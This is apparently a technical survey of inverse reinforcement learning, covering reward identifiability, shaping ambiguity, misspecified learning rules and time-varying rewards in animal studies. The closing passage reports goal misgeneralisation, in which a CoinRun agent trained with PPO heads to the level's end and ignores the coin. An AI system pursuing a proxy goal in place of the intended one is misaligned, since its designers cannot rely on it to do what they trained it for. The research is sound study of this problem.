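A perfectly optimal expert shows only which actions are best. As Cao and colleagues point out, its behaviour fits any constant reward. It also fits a reward that assigns any positive amount to the expert's chosen action in each state and zero to all other actions.

In the one-state example with rewards of 1 and 0, an optimal expert always takes the first action, but it could do the same if both rewards were zero. The learner's shift from 50% to 88% rules out zero rewards, which would have kept it at 50%, and also shows how much the two rewards differ. Recovering the sizes of rewards depends on knowing the update rule, because knowing only that the learner is no-regret is not enough.

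An optimal expert is an unusually uninformative comparison, though. An *entropy-regularised* expert has finished learning but still earns a bonus for randomness, so it takes every action with some probability. Cao and colleagues prove that its policy $\pi$ is optimal for exactly the rewards of the form

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. This is $\alpha \ln \pi$ plus shaping. An observer who knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature can therefore recover as much from this expert's fixed policy as from a learner's soft update.

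Recovering the sizes of rewards thus depends on the agent taking worse actions at a rate that is related to their value in a known way, not on the agent improving. Watching a learner rather than an expert helps in practice, because the observer can start earlier and see a wider range of states. But the observer needs two of the learner's policies and only one of the expert's, because a half-trained policy does not satisfy the formula above.

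### Why the scale stays open

If the observer does not know the temperature, it cannot recover the scale of the reward. Multiplying both the reward and the temperature $\alpha$ by $c$ multiplies every soft Q-value by $c$, including the entropy bonuses. The update depends only on $Q/\alpha$, so it stays the same. A learner that takes one action 88% of the time and another 12% has log-odds of 2, so the actions' Q-values differ by $2\alpha$. That difference is 1 if the temperature is 0.5 and 4 if it is 2.

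An unknown learning rate has the same effect. In the one-parameter example, the learner moves by 0.1 where the Jacobian is 0.25, so the learning rate times the reward weight must be $0.1/0.25 = 0.4$. A rate of 0.2 and a weight of 2 fit this, but so do a rate of 0.04 and a weight of 10. If the learner then moves by only 0.05 from almost the same policy, the observer can infer that the learning rate has halved, because the reward has not changed. So an observer who knows none of the rates is missing only one number, the overall scale.

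The missing scale matters most when someone has to compare different agents' rewards. An agent that has recovered two partners' rewards, each on an unknown scale, cannot tell which partner would lose more from a compromise.

### Whether learning speed could reveal shaping

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as a change in the initial Q-values. This largely answers the objection that a learner's rate of improvement could reveal that its reward is shaped. The objection is reasonable because engineers use shaping to speed up learning, and real learners do not work out exact Q-values before every update.

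Wiewiora considers Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each move, it adjusts one entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. One learner receives the shaped reward and starts from a table $Q_0(s,a)$, while another receives the original reward and starts from $Q_0(s,a) - f(s)$. Given the same experiences, both learners make the same changes to their tables.

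In the earlier case, $f$ is 10 on one square, so entering it carries a penalty of 9. A learner whose table starts at zero and whose learning rate is 0.5 lowers its estimate for entering that square by 4.5 after one visit. An unshaped learner that starts with an estimate of −10 for every action in that square makes the same change, because $0.5 \times 0.9 \times (-10) = -4.5$. An observer who sees the learner avoid the square cannot tell whether it received a penalty or started with low estimates.

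The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state. This condition holds for Boltzmann policies and for learners that usually take the best action but sometimes pick one at random.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the equivalence holds only under "unrealistically strict conditions", because both learners must receive the same sequence of samples. This requirement matters less to an observer, because after the same history the two learners take each action with the same probability. They are therefore equally likely to produce any complete recording, and even an observer with endless recordings could not tell which kind of learner made them.

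The answer depends on the observer not knowing the initial Q-values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows on a 25-by-25 grid that the benefit of shaping depends heavily on these values. Someone who wrote the learner's code might know that its table started at zero, and could then treat how fast it learns as evidence about shaping, but someone watching a person learn would rarely know what that person expected at the start. Wiewiora's proof also assumes a table, and a neural network might not be able to represent initial values that differ by exactly $f$.

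Gradient learners may offer another clue, because the invariance holds for exact gradients and most learners estimate theirs from a few sampled actions. The one-parameter learner from earlier starts with even odds and receives rewards of 2 and 0. If it updates after a single action, its parameter rises by 0.2 when it samples the first action and stays the same when it samples the second, for an average change of 0.1. If both rewards are 10 higher, the changes become +1.2 and −1.0. The average is still 0.1, but an observer who knows the exact parameters, the learning rate and the sampled action could tell the two cases apart after one update.

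In practice, learners usually subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the state's value, from the return before updating. The update then depends on the difference, so an observer who doesn't know the baseline cannot tell whether the return and the baseline are both 10 points higher, and the ambiguity comes back.

### Restricting the form of the reward

An observer can rule out many shaped rewards by assuming that the true reward depends only on the state. Shaping usually makes the reward depend on the action too, because two actions that lead to different states receive different shaping terms. Jacq and colleagues relied on this assumption when they recovered the reward in their grid up to a small constant.

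Assuming that the reward depends only on the state may not be enough to identify it. Suppose an endless game is played on a grid colored like a chessboard, and every move takes the agent to a square of the other color. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 10 from that of every white one changes no decision, because a black square followed by a white one adds $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. The new reward still depends only on the state. If the agent can bump into a wall and stay where it is, the colors no longer always alternate, and the same change to the reward can change the agent's decisions.

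Cao and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. In a deterministic environment, an observer can identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when a chain of links connects every pair of states.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features can remove more of the ambiguity. This is how LOGEL, the method of Ramponi and colleagues, can find unique weights in a single environment. If that assumption is false, the observer may still get a unique answer, but it will be wrong.

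### Observing the same reward in a second environment

Observing the agent in a second environment gives evidence about which reward it has without restricting the form of the reward, because shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment may change it in another. Observing the agent under a different discount factor can also help, because this changes how much future rewards count.

In the earlier example with states A, B and C, an entropy-regularised expert with a temperature of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 moves from A to B about 78% of the time. Multiplying the log-odds by the temperature gives a preference of 0.645. This could be an immediate reward for moving to B, or it could reflect the value of what comes next. A second expert with a discount factor of 0.5 moves to B only 67% of the time, a preference of 0.358. If $\Delta r$ is the difference in immediate reward and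 $\Delta V$ the difference in future value, then

$$\Delta r + 0.9\,\Delta V = 0.645, \qquad \Delta r + 0.5\,\Delta V = 0.358$$

The solution is $\Delta V \approx 0.717$ and $\Delta r \approx 0$, so the whole preference comes from the future.

This example is easy because the episode ends after the next choice, which makes the values of B and C the same for both experts. In general, the two experts have different value functions, and the observer knows neither. Cao and colleagues therefore ask whether a shaping in the first environment could equal a shaping in the second:

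$$w_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[w_1(s')] = w_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[w_2(s')] \quad \text{for every state and action}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ are averages over next states in the two environments. If this holds only when at least one of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is constant, the two policies identify the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the reverse in plain terms. Identification fails if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second produces the same function.

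Rolland and colleagues check the condition by computing the rank of a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. For a pair of seven-by-seven grids with three moves, the matrix has 147 rows and 98 columns, and its rank must be 97. If only the discount factor differs, the condition reduces to the one for state-only rewards, so two discount factors would not help on the chessboard.

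These theorems are about experts, but their condition also applies to learners that make exact soft updates. One such update, like an expert's policy, determines the reward up to shaping, so updates from two suitable environments would determine it up to a constant. A single recording might contain updates from both environments if someone moved the learner to a new maze halfway through training without changing its reward.

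When the policies are estimated, the two environments must differ enough for the contrast to exceed the estimation error. In the example, an error of 0.02 in the difference between the two preferences shifts $\Delta V$ by 0.05. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.88, the same error would shift it by 1, more than its true value. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that conditions that guarantee a transferable reward when the observer knows the policies exactly do not guarantee one when the data are finite.

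### Choosing which environments to use

An observer who can choose the environments can look for those that reveal the most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose them for an entropy-regularised expert, assuming the observer knows the temperature and the features of the reward. The paper measures how much each possible change in the reward weights would alter the expert's best policy in an environment. Shaping and changes to the reward in unreachable states do not alter that policy, so no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal them.

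The observer first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information about the directions it knows least about. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the expected shortfall of a policy trained on the recovered reward is at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm}$$

in the worst of the available environments, ignoring logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in the reward that these environments can identify together, and $d_\star$ adjusts this number for noise in the demonstrations. The theorem requires the first phase to take no more than half of the rounds, and it limits the number of demonstrations per round. The number of environments does not appear in the bound, so a large collection with many near-duplicates does not slow the observer down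 after the first phase.

A second theorem shows an additional error of order $g_\perp B^2$ for an environment outside the collection. Here $g_\perp$ measures how strongly the best policy in the new environment depends on parts of the reward that no environment in the collection can identify, and $B$ bounds the size of the reward weights. More demonstrations from the same collection do not reduce this error.

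Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of ten randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
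| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy cloned in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse in new ones than a simple copy of the expert's policy. The reward transferred better than the copy only when the observer had used several environments, although better transfer is the usual argument for recovering a reward. Actively choosing among the training environments made little difference when they were evenly varied and much more when some were near-duplicates.

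In a further test with 100 mazes, active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did with 100. The method often chose mazes the expert could not solve. In an open layout where the expert cannot reach any goal, it moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

Villin and colleagues' theory also allows for an expert that falls slightly short of optimal, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall. That error could be large for a learner early in training. An observer would do better to infer the reward from the learner's updates in each environment, though Villin and colleagues do not test this.

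### Feasible sets from imperfect policies

An observer who doesn't know the update rule can still rule out rewards if it knows roughly how far each policy falls short. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes each demonstrator by $d_k$, the share of its discounted time that it spends on each state-action pair. The observer declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on the demonstrator's shortfall and keeps every reward that satisfies

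$$\max_{d}\, r^\top d - r^\top d_k \le \epsilon_k$$

where the maximum covers every way of behaving that the environment allows. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale. The *feasible reward set* contains the rewards that satisfy the condition for every demonstrator, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink it or leave it unchanged.

The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below $\rho/N$, where $\rho$ is the share of time it spends on new state-action pairs and $N$ is the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited. A reward of $1/N$ on each old pair and zero elsewhere fits the earlier demonstrators, because they are optimal under it. If there are 20 old pairs and the new demonstrator spends 10% of its time elsewhere, the new demonstrator falls short of optimal by $0.1/20 = 0.005$ per step, so any limit below 0.005 rules this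 reward out.

Two further theorems bound how badly the truly optimal policy could score under any reward left in the set. The first says that its shortfall is at most

$$\|d - d^\star\|_1 + \epsilon$$

where $d^\star$ describes the optimal policy, and $d$ and $\epsilon$ are weighted averages of the demonstrators' behaviour and limits, with the weights that make the bound smallest. Applied to a learner's successive policies, this gives a strong guarantee if the last policy is nearly optimal and has a tight limit. The second theorem doesn't need a nearly optimal demonstrator. It requires, roughly, that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to exclude it.

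The experiments used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. When each demonstrator knew a different shortcut, the optimal policy's shortfall under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it stayed at about 0.55. In another test, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, much as a learner's successive policies might, and the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002. However, the final demonstrator was optimal, and a learner may never become optimal.

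Feasible sets do not remove the shaping ambiguity, because shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and so leaves every shortfall unchanged. They exclude a shaped reward only if it has negative values or its values do not add up to 1. A constant reward also satisfies every limit, since no policy falls short under it. The feasible set is therefore never empty, so an observer who sets the limits too tight and excludes the true reward gets no warning.

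Data from a learner can partly solve this problem. The method allows known performance gaps as extra constraints, so an observer could require each later policy to beat an earlier one by some margin. This would exclude constant rewards. If no reward then satisfied all the constraints, the observer would know at least one of its assumptions was wrong.

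## What happens when the assumed learning rule is wrong

An observer who infers rewards by inverting the wrong update rule can get a learner's preference backwards. Suppose a learner has one state and two actions, left and right, with rewards of 0 and 1. It currently goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. To update, it multiplies each probability by the exponential of the action's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The weights become 0.8 and $0.2e \approx 0.544$, so the learner now goes left with probability of about 0.595 and right with probability of about 0.405.

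An observer who assumes soft policy improvement with a temperature of 1 takes the logarithms of the new probabilities, −0.519 and −0.905, and concludes that left is better by 0.39. Right is actually better by 1. The learner still goes left more often only because it started out favoring left.

### How old habits look like preferences

The learner in this example follows a multiplicative rule:

$$\pi_2(a|s) = \frac{\pi_1(a|s)\,\exp\big(\eta\, Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)\big)}{Z(s)}$$

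Here $\eta$ is a step size and $Q^{\pi_1}$ is the value of an action without entropy bonuses. A learner follows this rule if it maximizes value minus a penalty for moving away from its old policy. A soft policy improvement has no factor $\pi_1$, so the old policy affects the new one only through the Q-values.

Dividing by $\pi_1$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)} = Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) - \frac{1}{\eta}\ln Z(s)$$

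The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it only shapes the reward. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state, as in the inversion of a soft update, leaves

$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)} + \frac{\gamma}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s'))\big]$$

In the example, the log-ratios are −0.295 for left and 0.705 for right, so right is better by 1, which is correct.

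This formula differs from the one for soft policy improvements by one term. With $\alpha = 1/\eta$, an observer who wrongly assumes a soft update recovers the correct reward plus $\alpha \ln \pi_1(a|s)$, which favours whatever the learner was already doing. In the example, this term is 1.39 higher for left than for right, which outweighs left's true disadvantage of 1. Smaller steps make the problem worse. If $\eta$ were 0.1 and the observer still assumed a temperature of 1, left would appear better by 1.29, because the update would barely have changed the old policy.

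The two formulas agree if the learner starts by choosing all actions equally often. Jacq and colleagues started from that policy when they tested their formula with exact policies, so the test could not have distinguished the two rules.

An observer can also make the opposite mistake. With only one state, the rewards alone determine the policy that soft policy improvement produces, so a second improvement changes nothing. An observer who applied the log-ratio to that second update would get zero for both actions and conclude that the learner was indifferent between them.

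### Tests on other learning algorithms

Jacq and colleagues ran their trajectory test on the small grid with four kinds of learner. In every case they assumed soft policy improvements and the wrong temperature. The first learner did make soft policy improvements. The second used soft value iteration, which revises its value estimates a step at a time instead of fully evaluating each policy. The third used Q-learning and chose actions with a Boltzmann policy. The fourth, called "random improvements", used no learning algorithm, and its policies were interpolated between uniform choice and the optimum.

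| Learner | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

The best possible score is 5.68. Jacq and colleagues conclude that their method depends little on the learner's algorithm, and that the observer does at least as well as the learner in every case. This is generous for Q-learning, where the observer's average is below the learner's, though well within the spread. The Q-learning observer also had the most data, 50 batches of 1,000 state-action pairs.

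The result for random improvements is also less impressive than it looks. A weighted average of the uniform and optimal policies ranks actions in the same order as the optimal policy, so an observer could find the best action in every state from a single accurate snapshot of the policy, without any theory of how the learner improves.

Ramponi and colleagues used their own grid to compare the soft-update method with LOGEL, which assumes policy-gradient steps. Their learners used Q-learning, the gradient method G(PO)MDP, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. LOGEL recovered the reward weights from all four. The soft-update method failed on the G(PO)MDP learner and needed more learning steps than LOGEL did on the Q-learning and soft value iteration learners.

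The failure on G(PO)MDP is consistent with the analysis of old habits, because a gradient learner changes its policy only slightly at each step. LOGEL also had an advantage unrelated to its learning rule, because it started with features that matched the grid's five areas.

LOGEL did less well on a learner that was further from its assumptions. In the driving test, the learner drew whole sets of driving rules at random and shifted towards those that scored well. Its policy was not differentiable, so the action-by-action gradient in LOGEL's equations did not exist. This may be why LOGEL gave crashes far too little weight relative to time. Another possible cause is that the observer's clone had a different form from the learner's policy.

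### What a good retraining score leaves open

An agent retrained on the recovered reward does well whenever that reward has the same best policy as the true reward, even if it is otherwise wrong. The next table tracks the multiplicative learner for three updates and gives the two estimates of how much better right is than left.

| Update | New probability of going right | Estimate assuming a soft update | Estimate from the log-ratio |
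|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | −0.39 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.834 | 1.61 | 1 |

An agent that maximised the soft-update estimate from update 1 would always choose the worse action. With the estimate from update 3, it would always choose the better one and get a perfect score, although the observer's assumed learning rule is just as wrong. By then the learner already tends to choose the better action, so an observer who mistakes that habit for a preference still identifies the better action.

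Something similar may have helped in the robot tests. PPO discourages the learner from moving far from its previous policy, and Jacq and colleagues also started their reward from a clone of the last batch. A high score in these tests is good evidence that the learner was heading in a useful direction, but weak evidence that the observer knew how the learner was learning.

A single fixed reward should explain every update, so a better check is to look for drift in the estimated reward, like that in the soft-update column. An observer can do this without knowing the true reward. In environments with many states, the estimate from each update has its own shaping, which makes the estimates harder to compare directly. The observer could instead fit the reward to all but the last few updates and predict the rest, much as Caliskan and colleagues predict other agents' next policies.

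### Optimisers, bonuses and replay

Practical learning algorithms differ from the textbook rules in several ways at once, and neither group tested these differences separately. Simple cases show how each one could affect the recovered reward.

With *momentum*, a learner adds a fraction of its previous step to the current one. Suppose the fraction is 0.9, the previous step was +0.1 and the current gradient contributes −0.05. The parameter then moves by 0.09 − 0.05 = +0.04. An observer who assumes plain gradient steps would conclude that increasing the parameter still raises the reward, although the gradient points the other way. An observer who knew about the momentum could subtract 0.9 times the previous step to recover the gradient's contribution. If the observer did not know the fraction, they could estimate it as one more unknown in LOGEL's regression.

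Adaptive optimisers are harder to correct for. The common optimiser Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so its first step moves every parameter by almost the same distance. For example, a learner might have one parameter for each of two states that it visits equally often. The better action is worth 2 points more than the alternative in one state and 0.02 points more in the other. Adam's first step would move both parameters almost equally far, so an observer who assumed plain gradient steps would judge the two differences to be about equal. LOGEL estimates a separate learning rate for each step but not for each parameter, so it could not correct this error.

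PPO usually runs with Adam and also clips its updates, which in the standard setting removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% at a time. An action with a probability of 0.2 might rise to about 0.24 whether it is slightly or vastly better than the alternatives. The log-ratio of new to old probability is about 0.18 in both cases, so an observer can infer the direction of the preference but little about its size.

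Some learners also receive an *exploration bonus* for trying unfamiliar things. The bonus drives their updates just as the reward does, so the observer recovers the sum of the two. A film viewer who tries documentaries out of curiosity would appear to have a taste for them. A bonus usually shrinks as the learner gains experience, but a taste may not, so an observer could try to separate the two by estimating the reward together with a term that depends on how often the learner has already tried each option.

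Many learners store their experience and update from random samples of it, so a change in the policy may be due to a trap the learner fell into long ago. Sivakumar and colleagues match each change in the policy to the trajectories in the same bundle, so their method could wrongly attribute the change here to squares the learner happened to visit recently. A complete recording would help only if the observer knew roughly how the learner samples its memory.

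Jacq and colleagues chose to observe a PPO learner, which made the policies easier to estimate but fitted the assumed update less well. Soft actor-critic, which learns from stored experience, would seem the more natural choice because it is built on soft policy improvements.

### Inferring the reward and the rule together

In the opening example, the learner improves under both explanations of the first update. If it prefers left by 0.39 and values randomness, the update raises its entropy-regularised return from 0.81 to 0.90. If it prefers right by 1 and doesn't value randomness, the update raises its expected reward from 0.2 to 0.405. Requiring the learner to improve therefore doesn't determine which action it prefers.

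*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any reward is compatible with an observed policy if the agent's *planner*, the function that turns a reward into a policy, is unknown. This is because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward. The result holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly and sees it in many environments.

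The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation of the agent's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together, and show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any that fit the behavior. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the agent ignores it. In another, the agent greedily collects a reward for doing exactly what it does. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the complexity almost unchanged, so simplicity cannot distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that works against the opposite goal.

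The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, citing the intricacy of human biases and people's disagreements about what is rational.

Watching an agent learn rules out some of the absurd pairs of reward and learning rule. If the agent already takes the only best action for a fixed reward, that reward cannot explain why it later acts differently in the same state. But a reversed pair can still fit. A learner that multiplies its probabilities by $e^{r}$, with rewards of 0 and 1, goes through the same policies as one that multiplies them by $e^{-r}$, with rewards of 0 and −1. Jacq and colleagues exclude the reversed learner by assuming that the agent improves according to its own reward. Armstrong and Mindermann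 call such assumptions *normative*, because observation alone cannot justify them.

### What the misspecification theorems cover

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. Let $f$ be the observer's assumed function from rewards to behaviour and $g$ the true one. Given unlimited data, the observer finds a reward $R_H$ that satisfies

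$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. The model is robust to the error if every such $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$. A weak form of equivalence requires only the same optimal policies, while a strong one requires the same ranking of all policies. The table gives the results for three common models of an agent that has finished learning.

| Assumed model | When the optimal policies are still right | When the full ranking is still right |
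|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | No error is harmless | No error is harmless |
| Boltzmann policy | The agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often | Only the temperature is wrong |
| Entropy-regularised expert | No simple description | Only the weight on entropy is wrong |

A learner early in training often fails to meet even the lenient condition for the Boltzmann model. The learner in the opening example takes the worse action 80% of the time, so an observer who treated its policy as a noisy version of the best one would conclude that the worse action is better.

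Skalse and Abate assume a fixed policy, but their definitions also apply to a function that maps a reward to the learner's next policy. If an observer correctly assumes a soft update but uses the wrong temperature, the error only rescales the inferred reward, so the observer still ranks policies correctly by ordinary return. The opening example shows that the same observer can rank policies incorrectly if the learner follows the multiplicative rule.

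An error in the discount factor is more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that, if actions affect what happens next, such an error can lead to inferring a reward with the wrong optimal policies under any model in which reward shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including soft policy improvements. They prove a similar result for errors about how the environment works.

Suppose a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 turns down 6 points now for 10 points two steps later, which it values at 8.1. An observer that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 would value the delayed points at only 2.5. If the observer knows both rewards, it can explain the choice only by assigning at least 3.5 points of value to the steps along the way. An agent trained on the inferred reward might then take those steps even when no points follow.

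These theorems require exact equivalence, and some of the negative ones may not hold if the observer can restrict the possible rewards, as LOGEL does with its features. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to lead to similar policies. However, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows an acceptable amount of error and still concludes that very mild mistakes in the behavioural model can make the inferred reward very wrong.

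### When part of the rule is known

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think their result makes the problem hopeless. They hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. An observer of a learner could, for example, assume a family of rules without knowing which member the learner follows:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_t(a|s)^{\kappa}\, \exp\big(\eta\, Q_t(s,a)\big)$$

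where $Q_t$ is the value of an action under the current policy. If $\kappa$ is 0, this is a soft policy improvement, and if $\kappa$ is 1, it is the multiplicative rule. Values in between describe a learner that likes randomness but is also reluctant to leave its old policy.

With one state and two actions, the rule becomes a straight line. Let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of the odds of going right, and $\Delta$ the amount by which right is better. Then

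$$\ell_{t+1} = \kappa\,\ell_t + \eta\Delta$$

The learner in the example has log-odds of −1.386, −0.386 and 0.614 in its first three policies. Its first two updates therefore give two equations, whose solution is $\kappa = 1$ and $\eta\Delta = 1$. The observer can now tell that the learner uses the multiplicative rule and that right is better, but it needs $\eta$ to find out how much better.

This method also tolerates noise fairly well. If the observer misjudges the middle value by 0.2, taking it to be −0.186, it gets $\kappa = 0.67$ and $\eta\Delta = 0.74$. Both numbers are off, but the estimated reward is still higher for right. However, the observer needs policies that differ clearly, because it finds $\kappa$ by dividing one change in the log-odds by another. If the learner uses momentum or replays old data, it may follow no rule in the family, and a good fit to a few updates could then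 be a coincidence.

### Mistaking learning for a changing reward

If we treat each policy in the example as the finished policy of an entropy-regularised agent with a temperature of 1, we infer that right is better by −1.39, −0.39, 0.61 and 1.61 in turn. This inferred difference rises by 1 at every update, although the true reward never changed. Neuroscience methods that let an animal's reward vary over time could produce this error.

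Ashwood, Jha and Pillow introduced one of these methods, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, in 2022 and applied it to mice. It describes the reward as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a value to every location:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k w_k(t)\, g_k(s)$$

The maps $g_k$ stay fixed while the weights $w_k(t)$ change smoothly. One map might mark the water and another the nest, so growing thirst would raise the weight on the water map. According to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), dynamic IRL predicted animal behaviour better than earlier methods.

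*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* lets the reward switch abruptly between separate functions. Its data include mice choosing between two options in a changing task. A mouse in this task could want the same thing throughout and change its behaviour only because it had learned which option was currently better. With switching rewards, the model might represent this learning as a change of intention.

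*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers reward weights that vary over time, and tests this on mice in a maze. At each moment, the method subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the quantity that drives the animal's choices. The remainder is the reward only if the animal already values the next state correctly. If the animal is still learning those values, its errors become part of the inferred reward.

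Letting the reward vary also makes it harder to identify. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that ambiguity can then arise at every time step, and proposes choosing explanations with as few reward switches as possible. This would penalize an explanation that needs a new reward for every small improvement. It would be less useful if the learner suddenly found a shortcut, because a single reward switch would explain the change as well as learning would.

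An agent can appear to be learning or changing its goal when the records omit information it used. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure and a quarter of the patients have low pressure, a quarter of the decisions look like mistakes. If the share of such patients rose over the years, the doctors would seem to be gradually changing their minds about treatment A, even though their rule never changed.

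Benac and colleagues estimate the smallest amount of hidden context that would make the doctors' recorded decisions look optimal. The method assumes the doctors are experts, so it would not suit someone who suspected they were still learning.

### Data that could separate the two

Economists use Afriat's theorem to test whether any fixed set of preferences could explain a series of choices, by checking for contradictions between purchases at different prices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* uses the theorem to detect agents that maximise a utility function.

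Suppose films cost \$1 and books \$2, and a shopper spends \$10 on two films and four books. The next week the prices are reversed, and she spends \$10 on four films and two books. Each week she could have bought the other week's selection for \$8, so each choice implies that she preferred what she bought. If she always wants more films and books, no fixed preferences can explain both choices. But we can't tell from her choices whether her tastes changed or she was still discovering them.

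Telling learning apart from a change in motivation requires evidence about what the agent experienced between choices. A learner with a fixed reward changes its behaviour in response to experience, while a change in motivation can alter behaviour without any new experience. If a mouse that knows a maze is kept out of it until thirsty, and then runs straight to the water, it probably did not learn the route while it was away. This evidence is weaker for learners that generalise or mentally replay past events, because they can change their behaviour in places they have not revisited.

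Reversals can also help distinguish changes in thirst from learning, because thirst goes away when the mouse drinks and returns later, whereas knowledge of the route should mostly last. Passive recordings rarely isolate either factor, but an experimenter could make the same mouse thirsty on several days and see whether its old behaviour comes back each time. Another experiment could keep thirst constant and vary only how much of the maze the mouse had seen.

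Brain recordings might offer a separate check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from mice exploring an arena with no explicit rewards, and found a correlation of about 0.3 between the average inferred reward and average dopamine activity, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Dopamine responses also change as an animal learns to predict a reward, so even a much stronger correlation would not by itself show whether the reward had changed or the animal had learned.

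## What a recovered reward shows about the agent's goals

An observer who recovers the training reward exactly may still not know what the agent is trying to do. The training reward explains why the agent's policy changed as it did, while a goal explains what the policy does now. Inverting the agent's updates estimates the training reward. To estimate the goal, an observer can apply inverse reinforcement learning to one fixed policy, which means looking for a reward under which that policy makes sense. The two estimates often agree because training favours policies that collect the reward, but one can also reward behaviour that the other penalises.

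### An agent that learned to go right

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on it with PPO for 200 million steps, using 100,000 randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

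The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. It generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the training reward. It missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that could not see the coin, so the coin may have had a small influence on its behaviour.

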